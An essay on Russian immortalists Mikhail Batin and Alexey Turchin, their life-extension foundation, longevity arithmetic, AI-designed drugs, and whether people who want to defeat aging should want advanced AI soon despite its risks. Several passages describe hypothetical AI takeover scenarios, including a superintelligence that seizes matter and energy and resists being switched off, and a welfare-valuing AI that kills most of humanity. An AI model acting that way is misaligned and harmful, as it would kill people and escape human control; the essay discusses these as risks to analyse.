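# Anti-aging urgency and caution about AI among Russian immortalists

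## The Russian immortalists and their foundation

An immortalist is someone who believes humanity should abolish death from aging and works to that end. Russia has had such thinkers since the nineteenth century and a small organised movement since the early 2000s, centred on Moscow and with ties to similar groups abroad. Two of its members, the businessman and regional politician Mikhail Batin and the writer Alexey Turchin, both worked for years at the Science for Life Extension foundation. They wanted medicine to defeat aging while they were still alive to benefit, and they saw advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible means, which gave them a reason to want it soon. But they also thought it might kill everyone, which was a reason to delay it.

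### From Fedorov to the transhumanists

The movement traces itself to Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a village schoolteacher and later a Moscow librarian who believed people could end death. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, Fedorov called on everyone, without exception, to join in a "common task" of making the living immortal and physically resurrecting every dead ancestor, settling other planets to make room for them. He was a devout Orthodox Christian and expected a Russian autocrat to lead the work. He also warned that technical progress would end in disaster without progress in morality and government. Dostoevsky admired these ideas, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky took up the idea of settling other planets. In the interview *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, Batin credits Fedorov with the idea that ordinary people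 could overcome death, but only by uniting.

Modern transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, reached Russia largely through translators, including Danila Medvedev, a financial analyst from St Petersburg. When he started, a Russian-language search for the word "transhumanism" returned three results, all irrelevant, according to *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, a biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. Medvedev put a Russian version of the movement's standard FAQ online in 2002. He then translated *The Prospect of Immortality*, in which Robert Ettinger proposed cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival.

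Around 2003 Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kiriluk organised the Russian Transhumanist Movement (Medvedev's biography gives the year as 2004). Pride, whose legal name is Valerija Udalova, had trained as a physicist and wrote popular science, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Valerija Udalova (Pride)*. Kiriluk, who died in 2022, translated the philosopher David Pearce and introduced scientists, officials and activists to one another. Around 2013 he also organised Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Members of the Russian Transhumanist Movement started the cryonics company KrioRus in 2005. In March 2007 Medvedev and other transhumanists gave a presentation in the Duma, the national parliament, at the invitation of the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party.

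The anthropologist Anya Bernstein met the immortalists in 2013, spent a year and a half among them, and wrote the book *The Future of Immortality* (2019). In her interview with Kuchinov, *Anya Bernstein*, she says they had little to say about what an immortal society would look like because they considered it more urgent to promote the idea of life extension, build a movement and do research. They told her that if they neglected this work, the chance that everyone now living would be dead within a hundred years was exactly 100 per cent. Bernstein sees some logic in this but also some political naivety, since the activists took for granted that there would always be electricity, working servers for their digitised minds and someone to top up the liquid nitrogen.

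### What the foundation did

Batin, born in 1972, made his career in Kostroma, a provincial capital north-east of Moscow. He trained as a social worker, ran a consulting company, and won a seat in the regional parliament in 2004, where he headed the committee on social policy. In *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging*, a profile on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, he says he became interested in aging in 1999. He was then running social projects, including work with gifted children, and he came to think that however well they went, everyone he helped would still face frailty, disease and death. He concluded that scientists would not get serious money for research on aging until the public demanded it, and that they were bad at creating that demand.

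He set up a Society for Life Extension in 2007, which organised rallies and petitions, and the Science for Life Extension foundation in 2008. The short biography *Mikhail Batin*, also on Lifespan.io, gives the same year for the foundation. Medvedev says he was its vice-president and chief planning officer in 2008 and 2009, which is consistent with that date.

The foundation's first large project was a research plan called *Science Against Aging*. It set out research tasks for the disciplines that study the mechanisms of aging. Batin meant it to serve governments as well as laboratories, so that spending on the problem would follow one strategy. Longevity Science Blog's *News from the 'Science for Life Extension' Foundation* (2009) contains a translated report of the charity evening in a Moscow café where he presented the plan. Prominent scientists attended, including the biologists Vladimir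 Skulachev and Alexei Olovnikov. The foundation had published a second working version that February and planned to bring a third to the world congress of gerontology in Paris. Batin said that completing the first phase of the programme would take ten million roubles, about $300,000 at the time. The foundation had three million and asked investors for the other seven.

In April 2012 the foundation, together with Russian and European gerontological societies, brought more than 250 researchers from 27 countries to Moscow for the second international conference on the genetics of aging and longevity. The speakers included Judith Campisi on senescent cells, which stop dividing and damage the tissue around them, and Brian Kennedy on the cellular pathway through which the drug rapamycin extends the lives of mice. The organisers wanted to identify promising work on longevity genes, drugs that slow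 aging, markers of biological age, and how environment changes the rate of aging. A third conference followed in Sochi. Vechnaya Molodost's *For prolonging life!* reports that foreign scientists came to one of the later meetings despite a "difficult international situation", and that the foundation, which organised it, considered longer human life expectancy the conference's main objective.

That summer the activists also tried to found a political party. Konovalenko's *Russians Create the "Longevity Party"* (2012) lists Batin, Turchin, the writer Leonid Kaganov and the activist Elena Milova among its ten initiators. The party's main goal was for people to be able to live as long as they liked while staying young and healthy, and it planned to press the authorities for research funding. To register, it needed a finished programme, at least two representatives in each of 42 Russian regions,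 and a founding meeting. The party was meant to win attention more than seats. Fight Aging!'s *The International Longevity Alliance* (2012) explains that even a small formal party gives a cause access to a wider audience in European political systems, as the Greens and the Pirate Party had shown. By December several such initiatives in Russia and EU countries had joined under the International Longevity Alliance. The Russian party seems to have gone no further than its preparations. Batin did not mention it when he later described his political work to Lifespan.io, though he did mention the rallies, the petitions, a regional government's support and his own seat in parliament.

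Bernstein later noticed a change in Batin. Four years before her interview with Kuchinov, Batin had argued to her that the cause needed only biology, not the social sciences or humanities. By the time of the interview, he was defining transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, in language close to Fedorov's. In 2017 the Russian transhumanists, including Batin and Turchin, had also begun to argue loudly that commercial competition would never produce immortality. Turchin was more insistent on this than Batin.

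### Turchin and the second cause

When the foundation announced its research plan in 2009, a reader of Longevity Science Blog complained that it ignored Russia's mortality crisis, in which men were dying younger than in any other developed country. A defender of the plan replied that "you can't fight for two causes at once". Turchin joined the foundation the following year and spent the next decade working on both anti-aging and AI risk.

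Turchin was born in 1973 and studied physics and art history at Moscow State University. He became active in the transhumanist movement in 2007, and at first he wrote about catastrophe. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page credits him with a book-length study of how humanity could die out in the twenty-first century. It also lists his Russian translations of papers that were then founding the field in English, including "Artificial intelligence as a factor in global risk", by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. These texts deal with extinction risk, the probability that all people die, whether from AI or another cause. Bernstein's complaint that the activists took stability for granted therefore fits Turchin badly.

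His later *Plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, a chart with some fifty pages of text, arranges every method of prevention he could find into a sequence in which each plan takes effect if the one before it fails. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe through five approaches at once: international control, decentralised monitoring, friendly AI (AI whose goals are compatible with human survival), greater resilience, and space colonisation. Plan B is to survive the catastrophe, and Plan C is to leave traces of humanity for whoever comes later. Plan D collects improbable ideas. Turchin put the chart on a website called Immortality Roadmap, and later applied the same scheme to personal survival in *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality* (2019). There, the first plan is to fight aging and other causes of death for long enough to be alive when advanced AI arrives, with cryonics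 and digital records as backups.

Turchin's work also includes Fedorov's idea of resurrecting the ancestors, but with AI carrying it out. In a 2019 talk, summarised on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* page, he treated death as a loss of information. He proposed that a future AI could recover that information by simulating human history in detail from DNA, documents and memories, and so recreate everyone who has ever lived. He founded a start-up, Digital Immortality Now, to collect data about living people for the same purpose, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*.

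The foundation was officially an organisation against aging. Live Forever Club's directory entry *Science for Life Extension Foundation*, last updated in May 2019, lists its aims as raising funding for regenerative medicine, gerontology, genetics, neuroscience and systems biology, and creating public demand for a cure. AI and global catastrophe are not among them. The only budget figure on public record, ten million roubles in 2009, was for the aging programme, and the conferences were about biology. The work on catastrophe was done by a single employee, Turchin, who also wrote about aging. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* (Turchin, Milova and colleagues, 2018) models the benefit of clinical trials of simple anti-aging treatments. Batin was a co-author, and three of the four authors gave the foundation as an affiliation.

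Most of the foundation's money probably went to aging, since an international conference costs far more than one man's writing. No accounts have surfaced that show what the foundation spent in any year, who its donors were, what it paid Turchin, or whether it paid him for his work on catastrophe at all. He may have done that work largely on his own initiative, in an organisation that tolerated it. In a 2019 newsletter carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that most efforts to prevent global catastrophe were being made in the United States, Britain and Sweden, and that Russia, with its poor management and high tolerance of risk, was a likely place for a technological disaster to begin.

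### Open Longevity

Batin's political method depended on the state responding to public pressure. He says this was still possible under what he calls mild authoritarianism, but that the authorities later crushed any genuine local initiative. He and Anastasia (Nastya) Egorova set up a new non-profit, Open Longevity, intended from the start to be international. He gives its founding year as 2020, although the foundation's directory entry of May 2019 already lists social media accounts under that name. He argued on Russian television against a full-scale invasion of Ukraine before Russia launched one in 2022, and afterwards he moved to Los Angeles.

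Batin calls the new organisation "a conscription service" for the fight against death. Its volunteers hold a monthly Say Forever Day, on which they ask strangers in the street how long they want to live and then talk to them about the science. The organisation also does research. The Open Genes team built a database of genes connected with aging, to help choose targets for combined treatments, and published a peer-reviewed paper on it. Open Longevity paid a laboratory in Istanbul for a year of experiments that switched combinations of four genes on or off in flies. The laboratory had preliminary results when the money ran out. Turchin sits on the organisation's advisory board.

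The last full account of the group is the Lifespan.io profile, which gives Batin's age as 50 and so dates from between mid-2022 and mid-2023. In January 2024 Live Forever Club's *Nastya Egorova* still listed Egorova as co-head of Open Longevity and vice-president of the foundation, so the foundation, the older of the two, had at least kept its officers. No income figures for either organization have surfaced, but the suspended fly experiment suggests that their income was small. Meanwhile the Russian state began to fund more of the research Batin had campaigned for, though nothing connects the increase with his campaign. The Russian Science Foundation, a state funding body, supported 43 projects on aging between 2021 and 2025, up from seven in the previous five years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Boosts Funding for Aging and Longevity Research as Putin Ponders Immortality* (2025).

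### Immortality or global catastrophe

Batin and Turchin combined their two subjects in a book whose Russian title translates as "The 21st century: immortality or global catastrophe?". It is usually dated 2013, but the publisher's English page lists it as Batin and Turchin (2012), *Futurology. XXI Century*. In this 263-page book for general readers, they argued that technical progress leads towards either physical immortality for human beings or a global catastrophe, and that the choice between them may be made this century. They believed that every person shares responsibility for the outcome, and wanted readers to take practical steps both to extend life and to prevent the catastrophe.

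In the introduction, on pages 5 and 6, they make AI the main question for both outcomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Either could in principle take over the study of aging, a field that Batin thought needed ten or a hundred times the money it had. Either could also be unsafe AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals or errors could lead it to kill or disempower humanity. Older texts, including many of Turchin's, call this "unfriendly AI". Only killing humanity counts towards extinction risk, since people who had lost control of their future might still be alive.

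When the book came out, both men were about forty, in a country where male life expectancy at birth was about 65. If biologists could not defeat aging in the next few decades without advanced AI, each year without AGI brought the two men closer to dying of old age. If AGI arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe, it might kill them and everyone else. Surviving aging and avoiding unsafe AI are compatible aims if safe AI can be built within a person's remaining lifetime. They conflict if making AI safe takes longer than that and the extra time would reduce the danger. The book takes its own position on whether more time would make AI less dangerous.

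## Why people who want to defeat aging want powerful AI soon

On page 191 of their book, Batin and Turchin advise readers to try to stay alive until about 2050. On page 133 they picture a world with friendly AI as one without death or aging. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to want advanced AI early, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. Death from aging is a great harm.
2. People can prevent it.
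3. Human researchers without advanced AI will be too slow to save most people now alive.
4. Advanced AI would be fast enough.
5. So each year of delay in building advanced AI costs the lives of the people who die of aging in that year.

Batin will turn 78 in 2050 and Turchin 77. Russian men who had reached forty when the book came out could expect to live somewhat past the national figure of 65, but most would die before their late seventies. The advice makes sense only if reaching 2050 brings much more than a few extra years. Immortalists think it does, because of what they call longevity escape velocity.

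### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per year. Suppose a woman of 70 can expect to live another 15 years. Each year she lives uses up one of them (slightly less in actual life tables, because she has survived the year). Suppose also that medical progress adds back three months in the first year, six months in the second, and so on.

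| Year | Expected years left at start | Added by medicine | Expected years left at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00 | 0.25 | 14.25 |
| 2 | 14.25 | 0.50 | 13.75 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 0.75 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 13.50 | 1.00 | 13.50 |
| 5 | 13.50 | 1.25 | 13.75 |
| 6 | 13.75 | 1.50 | 14.25 |

Her remaining life expectancy falls for three years, holds steady in the fourth and rises from the fifth, when medicine passes escape velocity. It keeps rising as long as medicine adds more than one year of life expectancy each year.

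In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey put the same idea in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, each extra year of age raises the risk of dying by about 10 per cent. If medicine lowers the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two effects cancel out and a person's risk stays at the level it has already reached. A 70-year-old in a rich country has a risk of about 2 per cent a year, and if it stayed there would live another 50 years on average. A 90-year-old with a constant risk of 15 per cent would live less than seven more years on average.

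De Grey concluded that people who got the first treatments just in time would probably live no more than 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while people a little younger would never become frail. If death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

In an exchange published as Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005), Rafal Smigrodzki objected that people who were already old would need more than escape velocity, and that most of the first immortals were probably babies at the time. De Grey agreed that nobody who spent long at even a 50-year-old's risk of death would have a good chance of reaching 1,000. At that risk, which is about 0.4 per cent a year in a rich country, a person would have roughly a 2 per cent chance of surviving another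 950 years. De Grey replied that his forecast already allowed for this, since he expected treatments to reduce the risk further.

People who did not age would still die from other causes, such as accidents. Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* uses a half-life of 500 years as an illustration: half of them would die within 500 years, half of the survivors within the next 500, and so on. That means an annual risk of death of about 0.14 per cent and an average of about 720 more years of life. If a treatment that restored youthful health arrived in 2050, someone who would otherwise have died in 2051 would gain about seven centuries, while someone who died in 2049 would gain nothing. A year's delay would therefore make little difference to most people, but the minority who died during that year would lose almost all the life they could have had. In a 2026 paper,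 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much danger would be worth accepting to avoid such a delay.

The seven centuries depend on a treatment that repairs old bodies, because a drug that only slowed aging would do little for a dying man of 85. They also depend on his getting the treatment. De Grey expected supplies to be short for a time and feared violence over access.

### How many lives a year of delay costs

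The United Nations estimates that about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 170,000 a day. Anti-aging campaigners usually attribute two-thirds of these deaths to aging, or about 110,000 a day and 41 million a year. The share depends on which diseases campaigners count as part of aging, since official statistics count deaths by disease. If all 8.3 billion people had the annual risk of death of the ageless person with the 500-year half-life, about 11 or 12 million would die each year, which would put aging's share at about four-fifths. That is too high for aging alone, because the calculation also removes most infant deaths and many deaths from poverty. Two-thirds is a reasonable working figure.

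How bad these deaths are depends partly on whether anyone could have prevented them. On a common philosophical account, death harms people by taking away good years they would otherwise have had. An 85-year-old who dies today loses perhaps six years if medicine stays as it is, and seven centuries if a cure was a year away. So the first premise is much stronger if the second is true. The bioethicist Leon Kass is apprehensive about indefinite life extension, but he and de Grey agree that modest laboratory successes could lead to it.

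Nobody has yet stopped aging in a human. De Grey argued that it is possible because the damage that builds up in the body as a side effect of metabolism falls into seven categories, and he could describe a foreseeable repair for each. The prominent gerontologists he was arguing against expected that drugs mimicking a low-calorie diet would extend human life by 20 or 30 per cent at most.

As a test of his view, he also predicted that with about $100 million a year, laboratories would probably treble the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of a normal life within ten years. Nobody supplied the money, and the ten years passed without such mice. Companies have since made bolder promises. In November 2025 the Chinese start-up Lonvi Biosciences announced pills that it said would let people live to 150. The Insider's sceptical report *Xi and I are gonna live forever* called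 Vladimir Putin's hope of reaching that age "dead on arrival".

No known law of nature rules out repairing an aging body, so the second premise is physically plausible. The argument for speed also depends on the repair becoming available within a few decades.

### What AI has contributed so far

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the most advanced test so far of whether AI can shorten the wait. The disease, which mostly affects older people, progressively scars the lungs for no known reason, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. One system ranked proteins that might drive the scarring and put TNIK, an enzyme that existing lung drugs do not target, at the top of its category. Another generated molecules to block it. The company's researchers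 report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. The industry norm is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, and published it in 2025 as *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

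Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on this measure, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Doctors regard about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters to a patient. But each group had only about 18 people, and seven patients stopped taking the drug because of liver toxicity. Four of those seven were also taking nintedanib, an approved treatment for the disease.

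Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approving a drug. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a conventional design in which 320 patients over 40, at about 50 hospitals, take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The company hopes to enrol the last patient by November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

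Insilico chose the target at the end of 2019, so even on this schedule the drug will have taken nearly eleven years. If AI had done its 18 months of work in a day, approval would still not come until early 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt and other reporters that AI speeds up the work before human trials, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

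Zhavoronkov's ultimate target is aging. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* (Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues, 2025) uses lung fibrosis as a setting for testing anti-aging drugs, and the company then looked for an effect on aging in the phase 2a patients. It used proteomic aging clocks, which *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements of many proteins. Forty-two patients agreed to have their blood analysed. Six clocks, built by separate groups, all gave younger results for the treated patients than for those on placebo. The largest effect came after four weeks, in patients taking 30 milligrams twice a day. The clocks that estimate calendar age put these patients 2.7 to 3.5 years below what was expected.

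Slower aging cannot explain a result of that size, because a drug that stopped aging completely for four weeks would leave patients only four weeks younger than expected. Either rentosertib reversed about three years of aging in a month, or the clocks measured something else. Lung fibrosis is an inflammatory disease that changes the proteins in the blood, and Insilico's researchers accept that they cannot yet tell slower aging from the effects of treating the lungs. The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told The Next Web that the agreement of the six clocks convinced him more than the size of the effect, because the clocks do not share features or training data. Their agreement is good evidence that the patients' blood changed, but clocks that all respond to inflammation would also agree if the drug had only reduced inflammation in the lungs.

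### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

The fourth premise concerns AI far more capable than Insilico's. A superintelligence might design a much better drug, but it would still have to find out whether the drug worked in people. If a treatment cut deaths among 70-year-olds by a fifth, about 8 per cent of a treated group would die within five years, compared with about 10 per cent of an untreated group. A trial would have to follow about 3,200 people in each group for five years to have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

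A reliable aging clock could shorten the wait to months. But to show that a clock is reliable, researchers must compare its readings with what later happens to people who take a treatment. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that any clock today might overstate or understate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can know in advance which. No medicines regulator approves drugs based on a change in proteomic age.

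Data are scarce too. *Longevity science is on the cusp of major breakthroughs thanks to AI* (Oreskovic, 2025) covers a 2025 conference where Princess Haya bint Khaled of the Hevolution Foundation, which funds aging research, said that health systems mostly screen people once they are old, although aging starts much earlier. Sophie Smith, who runs a health company, said that women of Middle Eastern, South Asian and African origin make up less than 1 per cent of trial participants. More powerful AI can learn more from existing records, but researchers still have to collect the data that are missing.

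However, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and an AI that could predict these failures would save years of testing. It could also design trials that test many drugs at once. It is unknown whether today's AI improves the success rate. Insilico Medicine acknowledged in *AI Meets IPF* that no AI-discovered drug had made it through clinical testing when the company published its phase 2a results. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to produce more and more drug candidates and warned in a June 2026 essay that the system for evaluating them may not keep up, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*.

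Slow trials do not by themselves weaken the case for building AGI soon. Suppose AGI takes a year to design a treatment that repairs aging, and trials take another nine, about as long as rentosertib will have needed. If AGI arrives in 2035, the cure comes in 2045, and delaying AGI by a year delays the cure to 2046. On this schedule, anyone aiming for a cure by 2050 needs AGI by 2040.

Delaying AGI would delay the cure unless something that does not depend on AGI is already holding the cure up. If nobody could design the treatment without a long study of human aging that will end in 2045, AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2040 would lead to a cure on the same date. Scarce data or unproven clocks could have the same effect. The fifth step is therefore too strong, because delaying AGI by a year would delay the cure by at most a year.

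### Treating aging without AGI

If medicine could defeat aging in time without AGI, immortalists would not need to hurry towards a technology they fear. Some anti-aging research does not need AGI. In REPROGRAM, a British study listed in the ISRCTN trial register, healthy older volunteers take metformin, fisetin or spermidine for three weeks, and researchers then count harmful senescent cells in samples of their fat. None of these compounds came from AI. But the study has no placebo group, and a fall in senescent cells would not show that anyone will live longer.

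Rentosertib came from specialised AI that falls far short of AGI, and the foundation hoped in its 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* that such narrow AI could help people now alive reach escape velocity. Zhavoronkov told the 2025 conference not to expect "multiple dramatic miracles" within ten years but many dramatic events within twenty, which would be in time for 2050. He runs a company with a commercial interest in this prospect, and he did not say how capable he expected AI to become in the meantime. In 2004, without counting on AI, de Grey thought effective human rejuvenation was at least 25 years away and possibly 100, which gives a range from 2029 to 2104.

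The value of AGI to an immortalist depends heavily on the chance that medicine will cure aging without it, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of living to see a cure if safe AGI arrives by 2040. AGI adds 45 percentage points if their chance without it is 5 per cent, but only 10 if that chance is 40 per cent. Since no treatment has yet been shown to extend human life by slowing aging, 5 per cent looks closer to the truth for people already in middle age.

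Young people have a better chance of living to see a cure for aging without AGI. A 20-year-old who lives to 85 has until 2091, which covers most of de Grey's range. A 75-year-old has perhaps twelve years left, and if a cure takes a decade of design and trials after AGI arrives, AGI would have to come almost immediately to save him. The date of AGI matters most to people between these ages, who might live long enough to benefit from it but probably not long enough to see a cure without it. Batin and Turchin, now in their fifties, are in this group.

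## Why unsafe AI threatens personal immortality

A cure for aging would not protect people from a catastrophe that killed everyone. In their book, Batin and Turchin describe personal immortality and the immortality of civilisation as one task at two levels, and call the second a necessary condition of the first (p. 196). People who want to live for centuries therefore have a selfish reason to worry about extinction.

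Personal immortality requires civilisation to survive as well as the species. Doctors would have to repeat most rejuvenation treatments as new damage built up. If a disaster destroyed the hospitals and laboratories but left some people alive in bunkers, the survivors would start to age again and die within decades.

Personal immortality requires civilisation to survive, but its survival is far from sufficient, since people have aged and died throughout the thousands of years that civilisation has lasted. The argument on page 196 therefore gives immortalists a reason to protect civilisation, but it does not establish how they should divide their efforts between that and curing aging.

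### The machine told to calculate pi

On pages 123 to 125, Batin and Turchin explain how AI could kill everyone, and they return to the danger on page 199. Their example is a machine told to calculate pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine can never finish, and every extra computer lets it find more of them. If it is far better than people at science and engineering, it has a reason to turn all the matter and energy it can get into computers. People need some of that matter and energy to live, and they might also switch the machine off. Its goal doesn't include keeping people alive, so it could kill them all without hating them.

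Even with a limit of a trillion digits, a machine could keep building computers to check that it had calculated them correctly.

The example assumes that the machine is powerful enough to overcome human resistance and that its goal takes no account of people. The second assumption seemed more natural in 2012 than it does now. A current chatbot asked for the digits of pi gives a few lines of them, because it has learned what people usually want from such a request. But a machine can understand what its makers wanted and still pursue some other goal that its training happened to produce. The danger therefore remains if developers cannot reliably control which goals an AI acquires.

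proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* describes an open letter that Turchin later wrote, and regularly updates, to a future AI that is considering whether to kill humanity. One of his arguments is that human bodies would supply very few atoms, so people are worth more to the AI alive. He is right about the atoms, since humanity's total mass is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. But an AI that covered the world's farmland with computers and power stations would starve people even if it had no use for their bodies. The physicist Stephen Holler told proto.life that an AI would keep pursuing its goals whatever arguments it read, and that any destruction would probably not be deliberate. Turchin gives the letter about a 1 per cent chance of working.

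An AI that cared about people could also kill them. Porter, a regular commenter on LessWrong, an online rationality and AI forum, discusses a story by a Polish economist in which an AI that values human welfare takes over the world. It reduces war and crime and cures cancer and aging. Then it kills 85 per cent of humanity for the sake of the environment. Some years later it makes digital copies of the survivors' brains and kills the survivors too.

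Porter finds the first killing implausible because an AI that had brought peace and prosperity could find a gentler way to protect nature. He takes the second more seriously. An AI might try to keep everyone alive but be wrong about what survival is, and so destroy people because it believed their copies were the same people. This possible mistake especially concerns immortalists because some of them also hope to survive as copies. The AI in the story also passes the test immortalists care about most, curing aging, years before it kills them.

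### What extinction would cost a person who did not age

The selfish argument depends on how many years a person stands to lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that a cure for aging would hold everyone's annual hazard, the probability of dying in a given year, at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At a constant 0.07 per cent, average remaining life is 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. This is twice the average for someone with a half-life of 500 years, whose hazard is twice as high. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

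His second number is 40 years, the time an average person alive today has left without a cure. He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result.

Batin and Turchin cite the British astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent in a century. If spread evenly, that is about 0.69 per cent a year. Annual hazards this small can be added, so a person who does not age faces 0.07 per cent from accidents and illness plus 0.69 per cent from extinction. Dividing 1 by the total gives a life expectancy of about 131 years, which means extinction risk removes more than nine-tenths of the years gained by curing aging.

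Someone who still ages, and who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, loses only about five of them on average. Other levels of risk give these results:

| Chance of extinction per century | Average years left without aging | Average years left with aging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,230 | 39.9 |
| 10% | 570 | 39.2 |
| 50% | 131 | 34.9 |
| 90% | 42 | 26.1 |

The last column assumes that everyone dies after exactly 40 years. Bostrom instead assumes that people today face a constant 2.5 per cent risk of death each year, so some live much longer than 40 years. On that model, the loss at 50 per cent is about nine years. Under either assumption, the same danger would take well over a hundred times as many years from a person who does not age. Older people with 20 years left and no hope of a cure lose even less, about 16 months on average.

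An ageless person could expect to keep even half of the 1,400 years only if the chance of extinction fell to about 7 per cent a century. Many people would consider such a world fairly safe, and a person with an ordinary lifespan would barely notice the difference between it and a world with no extinction risk.

The figure of 131 years is probably too low. In 2003, Rees gave our civilisation even odds of surviving the present century, but those odds include disasters that some people would live through. The calculation also applies his odds to every later century. If the danger lasted only for the first hundred years, a person who did not age could expect to live about 720 years, still only slightly more than half of the 1,400.

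Much of the danger from AI may be temporary. A country with nuclear weapons might use them in any year, so the risk builds up for as long as the weapons exist. The first superintelligence, by contrast, might either kill everyone soon after its developers switch it on or turn out to be safe. If it turned out to be safe, that particular danger would be over, and the superintelligence could then reduce the others. Bostrom suggests that one with the right goals could help people avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered diseases.

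Rees's 50 per cent covered several technologies, and biology worried him a great deal. Suppose that AI accounts for half of that figure, and that humanity cures aging without ever building advanced AI. The remaining dangers would still limit average life to about 240 years. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years therefore needs protection from those dangers too, and safe AI might be the best protection available.

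### Concern for the far future as self-interest

Turchin gave a more personal version of the argument in a LessWrong comment exchange, probably around the middle of 2025. The date is an estimate based on Porter's reply to what appears to be the same post, which he wrote while he was also commenting on Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May of that year.

Turchin's opponent complained that people now used "AI risk" almost only to mean a misaligned AI destroying humanity. The opponent blamed this on longtermism, the view that people today have a strong moral duty to the vast number who may live in the distant future. Longtermists were among the first to study AI safety, the opponent argued, so others in the field adopted their unusual priority. The opponent thought most people would care at least as much about an AI disaster that killed them and their families but left some of humanity alive.

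Turchin replied that he did not need future generations in order to care about the far future. He thinks aging and death are bad and wants to live indefinitely, and he can live for billions of years only if civilisation lasts that long. If nobody aged or died, there would be no future generations living after he was gone, so concern for the far future would be concern for his own life.

This argument answers the complaint about longtermism because a person can fear extinction for wholly selfish reasons. It may appeal to people who feel no duty to anyone born in the year 3000, but it covers a much shorter future than Turchin suggests. If a person's annual risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about a 49 per cent chance of being alive in 1,000 years and less than one chance in a thousand of being alive in 10,000. Half of the years they could expect to live would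 fall within the next 970.

An average lifespan of a billion years would require an annual risk of death of one in a billion, about 700,000 times lower than that of today's 20-year-olds. No living body could be protected so well from accidents, so Turchin's billions of years depend on something beyond medicine, such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups in different places. Bostrom mentions this possibility but leaves it out of his calculations. Anyone who expects only medicine to succeed has very little selfish interest in what happens after the next few thousand years.

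Extinction risk still matters a great deal within that period. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of dying out in each century, an ageless person's chance of being alive in 1,000 years falls from 49 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

The selfish argument also leads to a different ranking of disasters than longtermism does. A longtermist may think it far worse for everyone to die than for 99 per cent to die, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Someone who cares only about personal survival sees almost no difference between the two, since their chance of surviving the second is one in a hundred. On this point, self-interest supports Turchin's critic.

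### Whether death by AI is worse than death by aging

Earlier in the same exchange, Turchin himself had stated the most serious problem for the selfish argument. He wrote that if we ignore the future of humanity, AI risk becomes similar to the risk from aging, because either would kill him, his friends and his relatives. The only difference is the value of future generations.

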